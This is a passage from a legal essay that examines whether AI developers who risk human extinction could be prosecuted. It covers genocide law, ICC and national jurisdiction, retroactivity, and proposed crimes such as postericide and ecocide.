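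Myanmar had argued for a stricter test, requiring The Gambia to show at the outset that genocidal intent was plausible. The ICJ (2020) replied that it did not have to determine intent at that stage, even for allegations this grave. This gives a defender of premise 5 some hope, because if intent can be decided later, a state could perhaps obtain an order against a government that hosts AI laboratories and leave the awkward argument about premise 3 for the trial.

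The hope is slim, because in both cases the judges had some evidence of intent. United Nations investigators had already reported signs of genocidal intent in Myanmar, and the 2024 order quoted statements by senior Israeli officials about the people of Gaza. A case against a government over AI would have nothing comparable. A better guide is the cases that Yugoslavia brought against ten NATO countries in 1999 over the bombing campaign during the Kosovo war. Yugoslavia claimed, among other things, that the bombing was genocide. The judges refused to order provisional measures. On the genocide claim, they said that the bombing did not appear to involve intent "towards a group as such", a phrase from their own opinion on nuclear weapons. Since Yugoslavia could not get provisional measures against countries that were bombing it, a state complaining of a failure to regulate software companies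 would not get them either.

An order might not achieve much anyway. In April 1993 the court ordered Yugoslavia (then Serbia and Montenegro) to ensure that armed units under its influence committed no genocide, but the Srebrenica massacre took place two years later. Myanmar violated the court's order to preserve evidence. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that only the Security Council can enforce such orders, and that China and Russia might have vetoed any action against Myanmar. The United States and China could each veto action against themselves.

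### Which states may sue

A state need not be a victim to bring a case. Myanmar objected that The Gambia, in West Africa, had suffered no injury, and that any case should come from Bangladesh, where the Rohingya had fled. In 2022 the judges rejected this objection by fifteen votes to one. Every party to the Convention has a common interest in preventing and punishing genocide, so each owes its obligations to all the others (*erga omnes partes*), and any of them may sue over a breach. According to Human Rights Watch, this was the first case under the Convention brought by a country with no direct connection to the alleged crimes.

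Myanmar also claimed that The Gambia was a front for the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a group of 57 states. In *Application of the Genocide Convention* (2022), the ICJ found that The Gambia was suing in its own name and that an organisation's support did not change this. The 2026 judgment allowed The Gambia to claim reparations for the Rohingya. A small country worried about superintelligence could therefore sue even if it had no data centres, and wealthier allies could back it.

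A state that wanted to sue another for failing to prevent genocide would first have to make its complaint known. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, sued the nuclear powers at the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went forward, because the other countries had not accepted the court's jurisdiction. In 2016 the court dismissed those three because the Marshall Islands had not made its accusations clear enough beforehand for a legal dispute to exist. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it. The Gambia avoided this problem in its genocide case against Myanmar by sending a formal note a month before it sued.

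### The American and Chinese reservations

The right to sue depends on Article IX, but states may join the treaty with a reservation that limits or excludes that article. The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI laboratories, both made such reservations. China, which ratified the Convention in 1983, declared that it does not consider itself bound by Article IX.

The court applies such reservations as written. In 1999 it removed Yugoslavia's case against the United States from its list on the same day that it refused provisional measures. In 2006 it upheld Rwanda's reservation against a claim by the Democratic Republic of the Congo, holding that it has no jurisdiction over a state that has not consented, even when the claim concerns the most fundamental rules of international law. Five judges in the majority called it a very grave matter for a state to shield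 itself from a claim of genocide in this way.

In the most recent example, Sudan accused the United Arab Emirates of complicity in genocide against the Masalit, an ethnic group in Darfur, by arming the militia that was attacking them. The Emirates denied it. In May 2025 the court removed the case from its list by nine votes to seven, without ruling on the accusation, because the Emirates had made a reservation to Article IX. Such a reservation would also prevent the court from hearing a case about unregulated AI.

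The duty to prevent genocide binds the United States and China despite their reservations. Because of those reservations, however, no other party can use the Convention to take either government to the ICJ without its consent. Article VIII allows any party to ask the United Nations to act, but either government could veto action by the Security Council.

Britain would be an easier target. It has no reservation to Article IX, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Britain would also find it awkward to object that the applicant was not a victim, because it intervened with five other countries in the Myanmar case, citing the parties' "common interest" in the Convention's purposes. It could argue that its influence over DeepMind is limited because the company's owner, Alphabet, is American, but the court would treat that as a question of degree.

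The applicant would then have to identify the genocide that Britain was failing to prevent, and it could not. Even if the judges found one, their ruling would affect only part of the industry. Outlook India's *Rohingya Genocide Verdict* notes that under Article 59 of the court's statute a judgment binds only the parties to the case, so a ruling against Britain would not bind the American or Chinese governments.

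## Which court could hear a case, and against whom

A prosecutor who could prove every element of genocide would still need a court with jurisdiction over the accused. The people who run American and Chinese AI companies are subject to few courts outside their own countries.

### Nationality and territory at the ICC

The ICC tries only individuals, so it could try the company's managers in case C and a minister, but not the government, in case D.

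As Arab News' *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* explains, the ICC has jurisdiction over crimes that members' nationals commit anywhere and crimes that anyone commits on a member's territory. The United States and China are not members. The court would have jurisdiction over a Canadian engineer in San Francisco, because Canada is a member, but not over an American colleague there. The United Nations Security Council can refer a situation in a non-member country to the court, as it did over Darfur in 2005, but the United States and China could each veto a referral.

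To charge the American, a prosecutor would have to rely on territory. Her best authority is a ruling on the expulsion of the Rohingya from Myanmar, which is not an ICC member, to Bangladesh, which is. The soldiers used force only in Myanmar, but a deportation is not complete until the victims cross a border. The ICC (2018) held that it has jurisdiction if "at least one legal element" of a crime, or part of the crime, takes place on a member's territory. The judges noted that many countries define their own jurisdiction this way, including China, whose criminal code covers a crime if either the act or its consequence occurs there.

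By the same reasoning, if a system trained in California killed people in Lyon, one element of the crime, the deaths, would have occurred in France, a member state. The ICC could then try the American developers for genocide if a prosecutor could prove the other elements. The argument would also work without any deaths in France if another part of the crime took place in a member state, for instance if the company ran some of the training on servers in Norway.

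However, the ruling concerned deportation, a crime that often involves two countries. It did not let the prosecutor charge anyone with genocide for killing Rohingya in their own villages, because every part of those killings took place in Myanmar. Vagias's *Case No. ICC-RoC46(3)-01/18* records that one of the three judges dissented, but mainly because he thought it was too early for a ruling. The ICC's *Decision pursuant to Article 15 of the Statute* (2019) restated the test a year after the ruling.

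More importantly for AI, the test requires an element of the crime, and being frightened or endangered is not an element of genocide. As long as the system in California has killed nobody, what the people of Lyon have suffered does not give the court jurisdiction. German law is slightly broader. It treats an offence as committed wherever the offender *intended* the result to occur, so an attempt in California to kill people in Munich can count as a crime in Germany. The ICC's judges cited this rule but did not adopt it. Even if they had, it would not cover the executive in case A, because she does not intend to kill anyone.

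### The ICC in late 2026

On 9 October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the ICC itself. National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* reports that the sanctions freeze the court's property under American control and forbid Americans to deal with it without a licence. A temporary licence covers most of the court's operations until 7 April 2027. The order behind the sanctions is directed against any investigation of "protected persons", a term that covers Americans generally, so it protects the head of an AI company as well as a soldier. CBS News' *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court, vowing to dismantle it "brick by brick"* quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio: "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC."

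The International Criminal Court had 125 members on 23 November, according to Reuters' *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push*, but seven had started the year-long process of leaving. American pressure partly explains these withdrawals. *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (Quell, 2026) reports that Chad cited a phone call in which an American official asked it to reconsider its membership.

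None of the seven has a leading AI laboratory, so their departure would make little difference to a case against developers. The American demand that the court try only its members' nationals is a bigger threat to such a case. If the members agreed, the court could not try an American executive even if her company's system killed a million people in France.

Accounts differ on how likely ICC members are to narrow the Court's jurisdiction. Justice in Conflict's *ICC member states must reject US terms to weaken the Court's jurisdiction* (2026) describes growing signs that members are preparing to change the Rome Statute to satisfy Donald Trump. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) also warns of proposals to curb jurisdiction over non-members' nationals. But three diplomats told Reuters that there were no concrete plans to amend the statute and that blanket immunity was unlikely. One described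 a narrower idea, an exemption for soldiers on international missions, which would not protect anyone at an AI company.

The court also has no permanent prosecutor. AFP's *ICC prosecutor Karim Khan removed over 'serious misconduct'* (2026) reports that the court's members voted in July 2026 to dismiss Karim Khan after disputed allegations that he had sexually assaulted a member of his staff. They plan to elect his successor in December 2027. Until then, his deputies would presumably decide whether to seek an investigation, and the United States has sanctioned two of them as well.

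An American campaigner could at least send evidence to the ICC prosecutor's office. In November a federal judge in New York upheld the president's power to sanction ICC judges, but held that the First Amendment protects people who submit evidence to the ICC. *International Criminal Court judges lose bid to block Trump sanctions* (Russak-Hoffman, 2026) describes both rulings. If the prosecutor's office acted on the evidence and the judges issued a warrant, a country would still have to arrest the accused, because the ICC has no police and cannot hold a trial without the accused present.

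### A prosecution in the United States

American prosecutors would have no difficulty with jurisdiction. The genocide chapter of Title 18 of the U.S. Code applies if any part of the offence takes place in the United States. It also applies to genocide committed anywhere if the accused is an American, a permanent resident, or present in the country. A Chinese executive who flew to San Francisco for a conference could face charges there over work he did in Beijing.

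The statute punishes attempt and conspiracy in the same way as the completed offence, so prosecutors would not have to wait for anyone to die. It also sets no time limit on prosecution, and a future administration could therefore charge an executive for what she did in 2026.

However, Congress set a strict intent requirement. The accused must have "the specific intent to destroy, in whole or in substantial part", one of the four kinds of group "as such". The word "specific", which does not appear in the Convention, makes it harder to argue that knowledge is enough, let alone awareness of a one-in-ten risk. A "substantial part" must be large enough that its loss would destroy the group as a viable entity within its country, which is arguably a stricter test than the one international judges applied to Srebrenica.

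A company could be a defendant too. The statute applies to "whoever" commits the offence, and in federal law that word normally includes corporations. American courts hold a company responsible for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. If the directors of a biotechnology company used a model to design a pathogen against an ethnic group, prosecutors could charge the company alongside the directors. But they would have to find somebody at the company with the specific intent, so charging the company instead of the executive in case A would not solve the problem with premise 3.

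The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and the president appoints and can dismiss its head. Campaigners could not compel it to bring a case, because the statute creates no right that a private party can enforce. The president could also pardon the executive, even before anyone charged her, which would bind later administrations. The department appears never to have tried anyone for genocide under this law, although suspects from Rwanda and Bosnia have lived in the United States. It has usually accused such people of lying to the immigration authorities, which is much easier to prove.

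### Universal jurisdiction in Germany

Some countries claim universal jurisdiction over genocide, meaning that their courts can try it wherever it happened and whoever did it. Germany is the most active of them. Its 2002 Code of Crimes against International Law applies to genocide abroad even if the crime has no connection with Germany. In 2021 a court in Frankfurt used it to convict Taha al-Jumailly, an Iraqi member of Islamic State who had bought a Yazidi woman and her five-year-old daughter as slaves and chained the girl outdoors in the heat of Fallujah until she died. He had never lived in Germany, and was there only because Greek police had arrested him and sent him. The court found that he intended to destroy the Yazidis as a religious group, and sentenced him to life in prison.

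The same law could in theory apply to an American AI executive who changed planes in Frankfurt. But a German prosecutor may decline a case if the suspect is not in the country or expected to come, and prosecutors have been cautious with powerful Americans. In 2004 and 2006 the Center for Constitutional Rights and its allies filed complaints against Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, over the torture of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. The federal prosecutor rejected both. Belgium had an even broader law but narrowed it in 2003, after complaints against American leaders led Rumsfeld to threaten the funding of NATO's new headquarters in Brussels.

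A complaint about a training run that had hurt nobody would be far easier to reject than one about Abu Ghraib, where torture was plainly a crime and photographs and witnesses had documented the abuse. For genocide, German law also requires *Absicht*, the strongest form of intent, which means aiming to destroy the group.

Britain has more direct control over London-based Google DeepMind. British courts can try genocide committed in Britain, or abroad by British nationals and residents, but only if the Attorney General, a member of the government, consents. The government could therefore block a prosecution it opposed, and it would hardly need a genocide trial if it wanted to stop a laboratory.

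### No crime without a law

Even a willing prosecutor could not charge people with something that was not a crime when they did it. Lawyers call this principle *nullum crimen sine lege* ("no crime without a law"). It lets people find out in advance what the law forbids, and it prevents governments from inventing crimes to punish their enemies for past acts.

Article 22 of the Rome Statute applies the ban on retroactive punishment to the ICC, which can convict someone only if their conduct was a crime within its jurisdiction when it took place. The article also requires judges to read definitions of crimes strictly and in the accused's favour, which serves the same purpose and, as noted above, weighs against treating humanity as a protected group. The conduct may still be criminal under other law, but the ICC could not convict anyone on that basis.

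Genocide was a crime before language models existed, so charging a developer with it would not be retroactive in the simplest sense. But a judge would break the rule against retroactive punishment by expanding the definition to cover the developer's conduct, for example by reading "intent" to include recklessness or "group" to include humanity.

In 2015 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on a conviction based on a broadened definition of genocide. Lithuania had convicted Vytautas Vasiliauskas, a former Soviet security officer, of genocide for his part in killing two anti-Soviet partisans in 1953, using a later Lithuanian definition that included political groups. The court held, by nine votes to eight, that the conviction violated the ban on retroactive punishment because he could not have foreseen in 1953 that killing partisans would count as genocide. In 2019 it accepted a similar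 conviction, after Lithuania's judges had explained that the partisans were an important part of the Lithuanian nation. An AI developer could rely on the first ruling if a court added humanity to the list of protected groups. The second ruling would help a prosecutor only if the victims belonged to a group already on the list.

### Nuremberg and the "Berkeley trials"

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues in *Holly's basilisk* that developers should take little comfort from any of this. She imagines an AI disaster large enough to horrify the world but small enough to survive, though she calls it ghastly to hope for one. She predicts that the public will then want to punish the people responsible. She expects the accused to say that building superintelligence was not against the law, and to be told that the defendants at Nuremberg said the same and it did not save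 them. She suggests that people may call the proceedings "the Berkeley trials".

She also anticipates the defence that a worse competitor would have built the system anyway, and compares it to the Nazi officers' plea that they were only following orders. The comparison is harsh, but she is right that the defence would be weak in court, because someone who helps commit a crime is still guilty even if another person would have helped instead.

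The defendants at Nuremberg argued, mainly against the charge of waging aggressive war, that there could be no crime without a law. The judges rejected this, replying that the maxim "is not a limitation of sovereignty, but is in general a principle of justice", and that it was not unjust to punish men who must have known they were doing wrong. Elmore could apply this reasoning directly to executives who have said in public that their work might kill everyone.

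Besides the defendants' guilty knowledge, the judges relied on the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which Germany and other states had renounced war as an instrument of national policy. They inferred from it that planning such a war was a crime. War crimes were already recognised as crimes. The category of crimes against humanity was newer, as Elmore says, although Britain, France and Russia had used similar words in 1915 about the massacres of Armenians, and the acts it covered, such as murder and enslavement, were already offences. The judges applied the category cautiously and declined to include the persecutions in Germany before the war, because the prosecution had not proved their connection to the war.

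No treaty outlaws developing superintelligence the way the 1928 pact outlawed war, and governments have encouraged much of the work. An open letter about extinction may be evidence of what its signatories knew, but signing it does not make their work a crime.

The law against retroactive punishment has also become stricter since 1946. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States ratified in 1992, made protection from such punishment a right that states may not suspend even in an emergency. The Covenant makes an exception for acts that were already criminal under general principles of law recognised by the community of nations. Its drafters included this exception partly to protect the Nuremberg judgment. Elmore would have to show that reckless AI development is already criminal under those principles, and it is hard to see how she could when so few countries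 have regulated it. The US Constitution also forbids Congress and the states from passing retroactive criminal laws.

Her prediction could still come true. The Allies could hold the Nuremberg trials because they had occupied Germany and arrested the defendants, and governments that were frightened enough might find a way to try AI executives despite the legal objections. But this political prediction doesn't support the claim that the developers are breaking the Genocide Convention now.

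Ordinary criminal trials in Berkeley would be easier to arrange than genocide trials. If an AI system killed people in California, local prosecutors could consider murder or manslaughter charges under existing state law, which the federal genocide statute expressly leaves in place.

### Whether the threat would deter anyone

The threat of punishment can't deter anyone from causing human extinction, because nobody would be left to impose it. If the executive in case A is right about her odds, there is a 90 per cent chance that her system doesn't kill everyone, but a court trying to convict her after a harmless training run would face all the obstacles above. The threat of a trial is therefore credible mainly in Elmore's scenario, where the disaster happens but courts survive it.

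Suppose, using invented numbers, that the executive thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that her company causes such a disaster, and a 5 per cent chance that a court would then convict her. That gives her a 1 per cent risk of prison. She already accepts a 10 per cent risk of dying along with everyone she knows, so it might seem odd if a smaller risk of a lesser harm changed her mind.

It might, though, because she can do more about her risk of prison than about the risk of extinction. If she thinks her rivals would carry on without her, resigning might cut the chance of extinction only from 10 per cent to 9, but resigning before the dangerous project starts would remove nearly all of her own risk of prison. Elmore says that, in her experience, some people worry about being left out of the elite if superintelligence succeeds, but not about what might happen to them if the world decides to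 stop it. Elmore wants them to fear jail, and her title plays on "Roko's basilisk", a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes those who did not help to build it.

Research on ordinary crime generally finds that people respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity, which weakens the case for the International Criminal Court as a deterrent. The Week's *The war on the ICC* reports that the court has tried 34 cases in nearly twenty years and secured 15 convictions, five of them for tampering with its own proceedings. None of the convictions was for genocide. The political scientists Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons found in 2016 that governments killed fewer civilians after joining the court, though it's difficult to separate the court's influence from other differences between the countries. Governments that kill civilians also know that they are committing a crime, whereas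 an executive whose lawyers tell her that a genocide charge would probably fail has much less to fear.

The threat of prosecution could also do harm. A prosecutor could use Evan Hubinger's estimate of the danger because he published it, so a company that expected a trial might tell its staff to stop recording such estimates. Outsiders would then know less about the risk. People who thought they were already liable might also resist a pause, since admitting that the work was too dangerous to continue would help to convict them. One reader who replied to Elmore was willing to let the companies' leaders "get away with everything" if a pause came soon, and to demand an international tribunal only if a disaster came first. Such an offer gives the leaders a reason to stop, but nobody can guarantee it.

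Deterrence is more plausible in case C. A manager who renews a contract with a murderous army can learn what the army is doing and end the contract, and survivors and records would be available for a later trial.

### What an AI moratorium could borrow from the ICC

The ICC might be more useful as a model for enforcing a new treaty than as a court for trying developers under the Genocide Convention. In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, an article for the international law blog Opinio Juris, Pearce assumes that states have agreed to halt the most dangerous AI development, perhaps by limiting computing power. Inspectors can check compliance using methods from nuclear disarmament. But weapons treaties mainly bind governments, while companies and individual researchers do most AI development, so he looks to the ICC as the leading example of an international body that enforces obligations on people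 rather than states.

He does not suggest that the ICC could try developers now. He thinks it improbable that states would agree to put dangerous AI development under an international criminal court, and notes that the crimes the ICC already covers may seem far more heinous than pushing the limits of permissible research. The ICC is also a poor fit because it focuses on individuals, while a moratorium would mainly apply to corporations. He points to the European Union's AI Act, with fines of up to €35 million, as a closer precedent for penalizing companies.

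Pearce recommends borrowing the ICC's principle of complementarity, under which the court acts only when national authorities are unwilling or unable to. Each country would police the laboratories in its territory, and an international body would step in if that country failed to do so. Without some international oversight, a company could do forbidden work in one country and sell the results in another, which he calls the "Lax AI Regulation Loophole". He also recommends studying ICC members' duties to help with investigations, since a company's data centres, staff and headquarters may be in different countries.

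States have not always fulfilled those duties. Tajikistan was obliged to arrest Vladimir Putin when he visited in October 2025 but did not. The International Criminal Court criticised Tajikistan the following March, and in November the country gave notice that it was leaving the court, according to Israel National News' *Trump's campaign against ICC gains Momentum as Tajikistan moves to leave*. A country that wanted to shelter an AI company could similarly withdraw from a moratorium.

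Finally, Pearce suggests that AI researchers study the political history of the ICC, especially the disputes over sovereignty, regional bias and legitimacy. The sanctions of 2026 have made that advice more pressing. Other countries could run the ICC without the United States and China, but a moratorium that those two did not join would not cover most of the companies it was meant to stop.

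## Crimes that would cover endangering humanity

A criminal law against endangering everyone would have to drop two of genocide's requirements, the protected group and the special intent to destroy it. Extermination, an existing crime against humanity, requires neither, so it is the natural charge to consider next.

### Extermination

Extermination is killing on a large scale, either directly or by depriving people of things such as food and medicine. The victims can be any civilians. The judges who acquitted Milomir Stakić of genocide convicted him of extermination, a charge that did not depend on whether "non-Serbs" were a group. Paylan and Klonowiecka-Milart explain in *Examining the Origins of Crimes against Humanity and Genocide* that neither extermination nor genocide includes the other, and that a court can convict one person of both for the same acts.

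For extermination, Article 7 of the Rome Statute instead requires that the killing be part of a widespread or systematic attack directed against a civilian population. A state or organisation must have had a policy of carrying out such an attack, and the accused must have known about the attack.

Some of this is easier to satisfy than it sounds. The attack need not be military. A company might count as an organisation, because in 2010 ICC judges looking at election violence in Kenya held that a private group can qualify if it is capable of acts that infringe on basic human values. (One of the three judges, Hans-Peter Kaul, thought that only bodies resembling a state should count.)

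The executive in case A would still have a good defence. The ICC's *Elements of Crimes* requires the organisation to actively promote or encourage the attack, whereas her company's policy is to train models and sell access to them. Judges have held that civilians must be the primary target of the attack rather than incidental victims. She also cannot know about an attack that nobody is carrying out. For the killing itself, the appeals judges in Stakić's case required an intention to kill on a large scale or to impose conditions that would cause deaths on that scale. At the ICC, she could rely on Article 30, under which awareness of a one-in-ten risk is not enough.

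Polluters benefit from the same gap. *200 Words to Save the Planet* (Mackintosh, 2021) discusses Cerro de Pasco, a Peruvian town poisoned by toxic metals. A court could treat the poisoning as a crime against humanity only if it amounted to a widespread and systematic attack on the townspeople. A company that poisons a town while mining is reckless in much the same way as the executive. Mackintosh concludes that existing international crimes do not cover most serious environmental damage.

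Article 7 ends with "other inhumane acts", a catch-all category whose importance Donat Cattin has stressed. It can cover methods the drafters did not foresee, but such acts must still be part of an attack on civilians.

Extermination is more useful in case C because a prosecutor would not have to prove that a supplier accused of complicity knew of an aim to destroy a group. The genocide charge against Frans van Anraat failed because that knowledge was not proven.

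States are negotiating a treaty on crimes against humanity, which, unlike genocide, have never had their own global convention. The General Assembly has decided to send a draft to a negotiating conference, a decision the International Commission of Jurists (2026) calls a milestone. A state could propose adding reckless endangerment. States can suggest changes throughout the process, although only those submitted by an April deadline go into the official compilation (Human Rights Watch, 2025). But adding reckless endangerment would be a large change, because the draft takes its definition from the Rome Statute, including the requirements of an attack and a policy.

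### Omnicide

Émile Torres wants a separate convention on omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity. Torres considers it urgent because technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses may soon let many governments, and even small groups, cause human extinction on their own.

An omnicide convention would solve the group problem. If it punished conspiracy and incitement as Article III does, the two directors who voted for a training run because they hoped it would end humanity would be guilty of conspiracy. The advocate who told a hall full of engineers to release a deadly system that night would be guilty of incitement. Its drafters would need to decide whether sparing a few people is a defence, since it would be absurd to acquit a man who killed everyone except his own family.

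Making omnicide a crime would change the law on individuals less than it might seem, since anyone who tries to kill all human beings is already guilty of attempted murder in most countries. A duty on states to prevent omnicide would be a bigger change. But a government that knew only of a possible accident would not breach that duty by failing to prevent it, just as it would not breach the duty to prevent genocide, because nobody would intend omnicide.

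This crime would not cover the executive in case A either, because it still requires intent. A legislature could add a lesser offence for people who knowingly create a serious danger of extinction, much as the law has manslaughter as well as murder.

### Postericide

In *Endangering Humanity* (2017), the political theorist Catriona McKinnon proposes a crime of postericide, defined as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". The conduct must be systematic, and McKinnon expects that realistically only groups such as states and multinational companies could engage in it. International courts would have to decide which individuals to hold responsible for the group's conduct.

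How near humanity is to extinction depends on more than how many people are left. A few thousand humans who could reproduce reliably might be safe, while eight billion would be near extinction if an accident were going to kill them all tomorrow. McKinnon therefore looks for an "extinction mechanism", a process that will wipe out the species if it continues. A person commits postericide by creating such a mechanism or making one worse.

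Postericide is modeled on drunk driving. The law punishes driving with too much alcohol in the blood because it tends to kill people, so a prosecutor need not show that a particular driver nearly hit anyone. A court could likewise convict someone of postericide even if no one had died, which is a great advantage over any crime that requires an extinction to have happened. The prosecutor also would not need to prove an intent to kill, as she would for an attempt.

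McKinnon bases the argument for including postericide in international criminal law on people's security, not on the loss of the species. Philosophers have given other reasons to regret extinction, such as the loss of future knowledge, or the thought that our own projects would mean less if nobody came after us. McKinnon doubts that criminal courts exist to protect such things. They do exist to protect people's basic rights, which nobody can enjoy without reasonable security, including some confidence that it will last. An extinction mechanism would destroy that security for everyone, now and for generations.

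In his theory of crimes against humanity, the philosopher Larry May holds that an international crime must target people for characteristics such as their ethnicity or religion. Postericide does not qualify on this view, for much the same reason that killing everyone is hard to call genocide. McKinnon rejects this requirement and prefers the view of Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman, who think international law may intervene when a state commits or permits widespread or systematic violations of basic rights, whoever the victims are.

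McKinnon also draws on Antony Duff, who sees a criminal trial as a community calling one of its members to account. For postericide, that community would be humanity, which could include people not yet born.

I find the argument persuasive for dangers that have already begun to disrupt people's lives. It is weaker for a training run that ends harmlessly and most people never hear about. Those people's rights were at risk, but it is less obvious that anyone violated them. This objection isn't decisive, because domestic law punishes drunk drivers who hurt nobody, but international courts normally deal with conduct that did much more than create a danger.

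### How much danger postericide requires

McKinnon borrows a test from the philosopher Henry Shue instead of giving a percentage. Under this test, people should stop asking about exact probabilities if three conditions hold. The possible loss must be massive. It must be significantly likely, because the mechanism behind it is well understood and the conditions for it are accumulating. And preventing the loss must not be too burdensome, given what is at stake.

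The executive's estimate clearly involves a massive loss, but likelihood is harder to establish. McKinnon puts AI among the "technological" catastrophes, along with nanotechnology and particle accelerator accidents, about which there is far less evidence or reliable theory than about global warming. If nobody understands the mechanism well, the executive's conduct might not meet Shue's test, even though her own estimate is frightening.

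A prosecutor could answer that 10 per cent is high by any standard McKinnon mentions. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, or about 9.5 per cent over a century. The prosecutor would also need expert evidence that the executive's fear is well founded, since a court could hardly convict her of endangering humanity if the AI were harmless.

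The state of mind is easier to prove, although McKinnon's account of recklessness could give the executive a defence. On that account, a reckless person is conscious that the danger she imposes is impermissible. The executive may sincerely believe it is permissible, perhaps because a less careful company would take her place. A legislature could avoid this defence by requiring only that she knew of the danger and that it was in fact unjustified. With that change, and with good evidence that the danger was real, she could be guilty of postericide. Premise 3 would no longer matter, because recklessness would be enough.

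### Ecocide as a drafted example

McKinnon says that international criminal law has no precedent for a crime of endangerment. The Stop Ecocide Foundation's *Commentary and Core Text* (2021), in which twelve legal experts define ecocide, proposes one: the war crime of launching an attack in the knowledge that it will do clearly excessive damage to civilians or the environment. A soldier can be guilty of this even if the damage never occurs. But he must know that the attack *will* cause it, so the precedent does not extend to someone who thinks the damage probably won't happen.

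The panel lowered this standard for ecocide. Its definition covers "unlawful or wanton acts" by people who know of "a substantial likelihood" that they will do severe environmental damage, provided the damage is also widespread or long-term. According to Adigun (2024), sufficiently endangering the environment is enough, even if the harm does not materialise. Gillett (2023), in *A Tale of Two Definitions*, counts this focus on endangerment among four elements of the crime that need strengthening.

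Parts of the text would fit human extinction well. "Severe" damage includes grave impacts on human life, and damage is "widespread" if an entire species suffers it. In the scenario where machines cover farmland with solar panels until most people starve, the environmental damage would be obvious. If a system killed people with a pathogen but left forests unharmed, a judge would have to decide whether the death of humanity counts as damage to the environment. The drafters defined the environment to include the biosphere, which arguably includes people, but ICC judges must interpret the definitions of crimes strictly.

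The panel did not say what counts as a substantial likelihood. The Yugoslav tribunal used the same phrase for people who order an act that may lead to a crime. In Tihomir Blaškić's case, its appeals judges held that knowing of just any risk, however low, was not enough, but they gave no figure. The executive's lawyers could fairly argue that a 10 per cent chance falls short. A prosecutor could reply that people would call a 10 per cent chance of a dam bursting substantial.

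A substantial likelihood of damage makes someone guilty only if the act is also unlawful or wanton. Breaking a national law can make an act unlawful, but few laws forbid dangerous AI research, so a prosecutor would usually have to prove wantonness. The panel defines this as reckless disregard for damage that would be "clearly excessive" compared with the expected social and economic benefits.

### What probability is criminal, and who estimates it

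Records of drunk-driving deaths give legislators some basis for choosing an alcohol limit, but there are no comparable records for setting a limit on extinction risk. McKinnon replies that people can know an action makes a disaster more likely without knowing by how much. That is true, but developers should be able to find out in advance which training runs are criminal, just as drivers can find out the alcohol limit before they set off.

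Relying on the accused's own estimate would be unfair. Suppose a rival trains an identical model but puts the chance of extinction at one in ten thousand. He might go free while the executive went to prison, although both created the same danger. Such a rule would also encourage silence, as the threat of a genocide trial might. McKinnon concedes that secrecy among very rich and powerful people could make extinction more likely than it would have been without the law.

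A court would do better to ask separately how dangerous the work was and what the accused knew. Independent experts could testify about the danger, so a reckless optimist could not avoid conviction merely by giving a low estimate of the risk. But the experts would disagree, perhaps by a factor of a thousand, and reasonable doubt in a criminal trial should favor the accused.

Legislators could define some of the conduct more precisely. Killean, in *Should Ecocide Be Added to the Rome Statute?*, suggests combining a general definition of ecocide with examples of forbidden acts and a catch-all category for unforeseen ones. For AI, the examples might include deliberately removing a safeguard against loss of control. People would then have fairer warning of what is forbidden, and a court could convict without first deciding how likely extinction was.

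A fixed risk limit would leave a loophole. If the law forbade only projects with at least a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, a company could run one project with a 9 per cent risk every year. After ten years, the combined risk would be about 61 per cent if the risks were independent. The ecocide panel avoided part of this problem by treating "acts" as including cumulative acts.

### Whether ordinary industry and research would be caught

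The panel recognised that legal and useful activities, such as building houses and transport links, can do severe environmental damage, so it also required the acts to be unlawful or wanton. A law on extinction would face less of this difficulty, because building houses does not threaten to kill everyone, but such a law might deter valuable research. A virologist studying a dangerous pathogen may be trying to prevent the next pandemic. McKinnon's list of possible catastrophes includes an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider going wrong, and physicists should not risk prosecution whenever someone imagines a new way for an experiment to end the world.

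Requiring proof of a serious danger, not just an imaginable one, would protect most of these people. McKinnon also excludes people who contribute to climate change through their daily lives, and focuses on agents with much more influence.

Deciding whom to charge inside an AI company would be harder. Daniel Odonkor raises a similar problem in the same ICC Forum debate as Killean's article. About 1.1 million people mine illegally in Ghana, destroying rivers and forests, but Odonkor does not regard them as environmental criminals in any meaningful moral sense. He blames those who organise and profit from the work. Software engineers are not poor like Ghana's miners, but a prosecutor could similarly start with the people who approve a training run. It would be perverse if an extinction law drove people like Evan Hubinger, whose research is meant to make AI safer, out of the companies while the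 training continued.

### Whether benefits can justify the risk

The executive will probably say that she hopes to cure diseases and make everyone richer. Under the ecocide panel's test, a court would have to weigh those benefits against the danger. Killean thinks the prosecutor would have to prove that the accused herself recognised the harm would be clearly excessive, and an enthusiastic executive might honestly deny having recognised this.

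A large enough promised benefit can make almost any risk look acceptable. The executive's estimate implies 800 million expected deaths, roughly the number that occur worldwide in thirteen years at the current rate of about 60 million a year. If she believed that her system would end all death, and that a safer version would take twenty years longer, she could claim that going ahead would save lives on average. This calculation leaves out future generations and assumes a benefit that nobody has shown to be possible. But it weighs expected deaths, which is the same kind of reasoning that makes her conduct look so terrible.

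One solution is to forbid some risks whatever the benefit. Killean suggests this for the extinction of a species or the destruction of a unique ecosystem, and cites a precedent in the laws of war. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibits attacks that do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment, regardless of the military benefit. If the law can protect other species absolutely, it could surely protect humanity in the same way.

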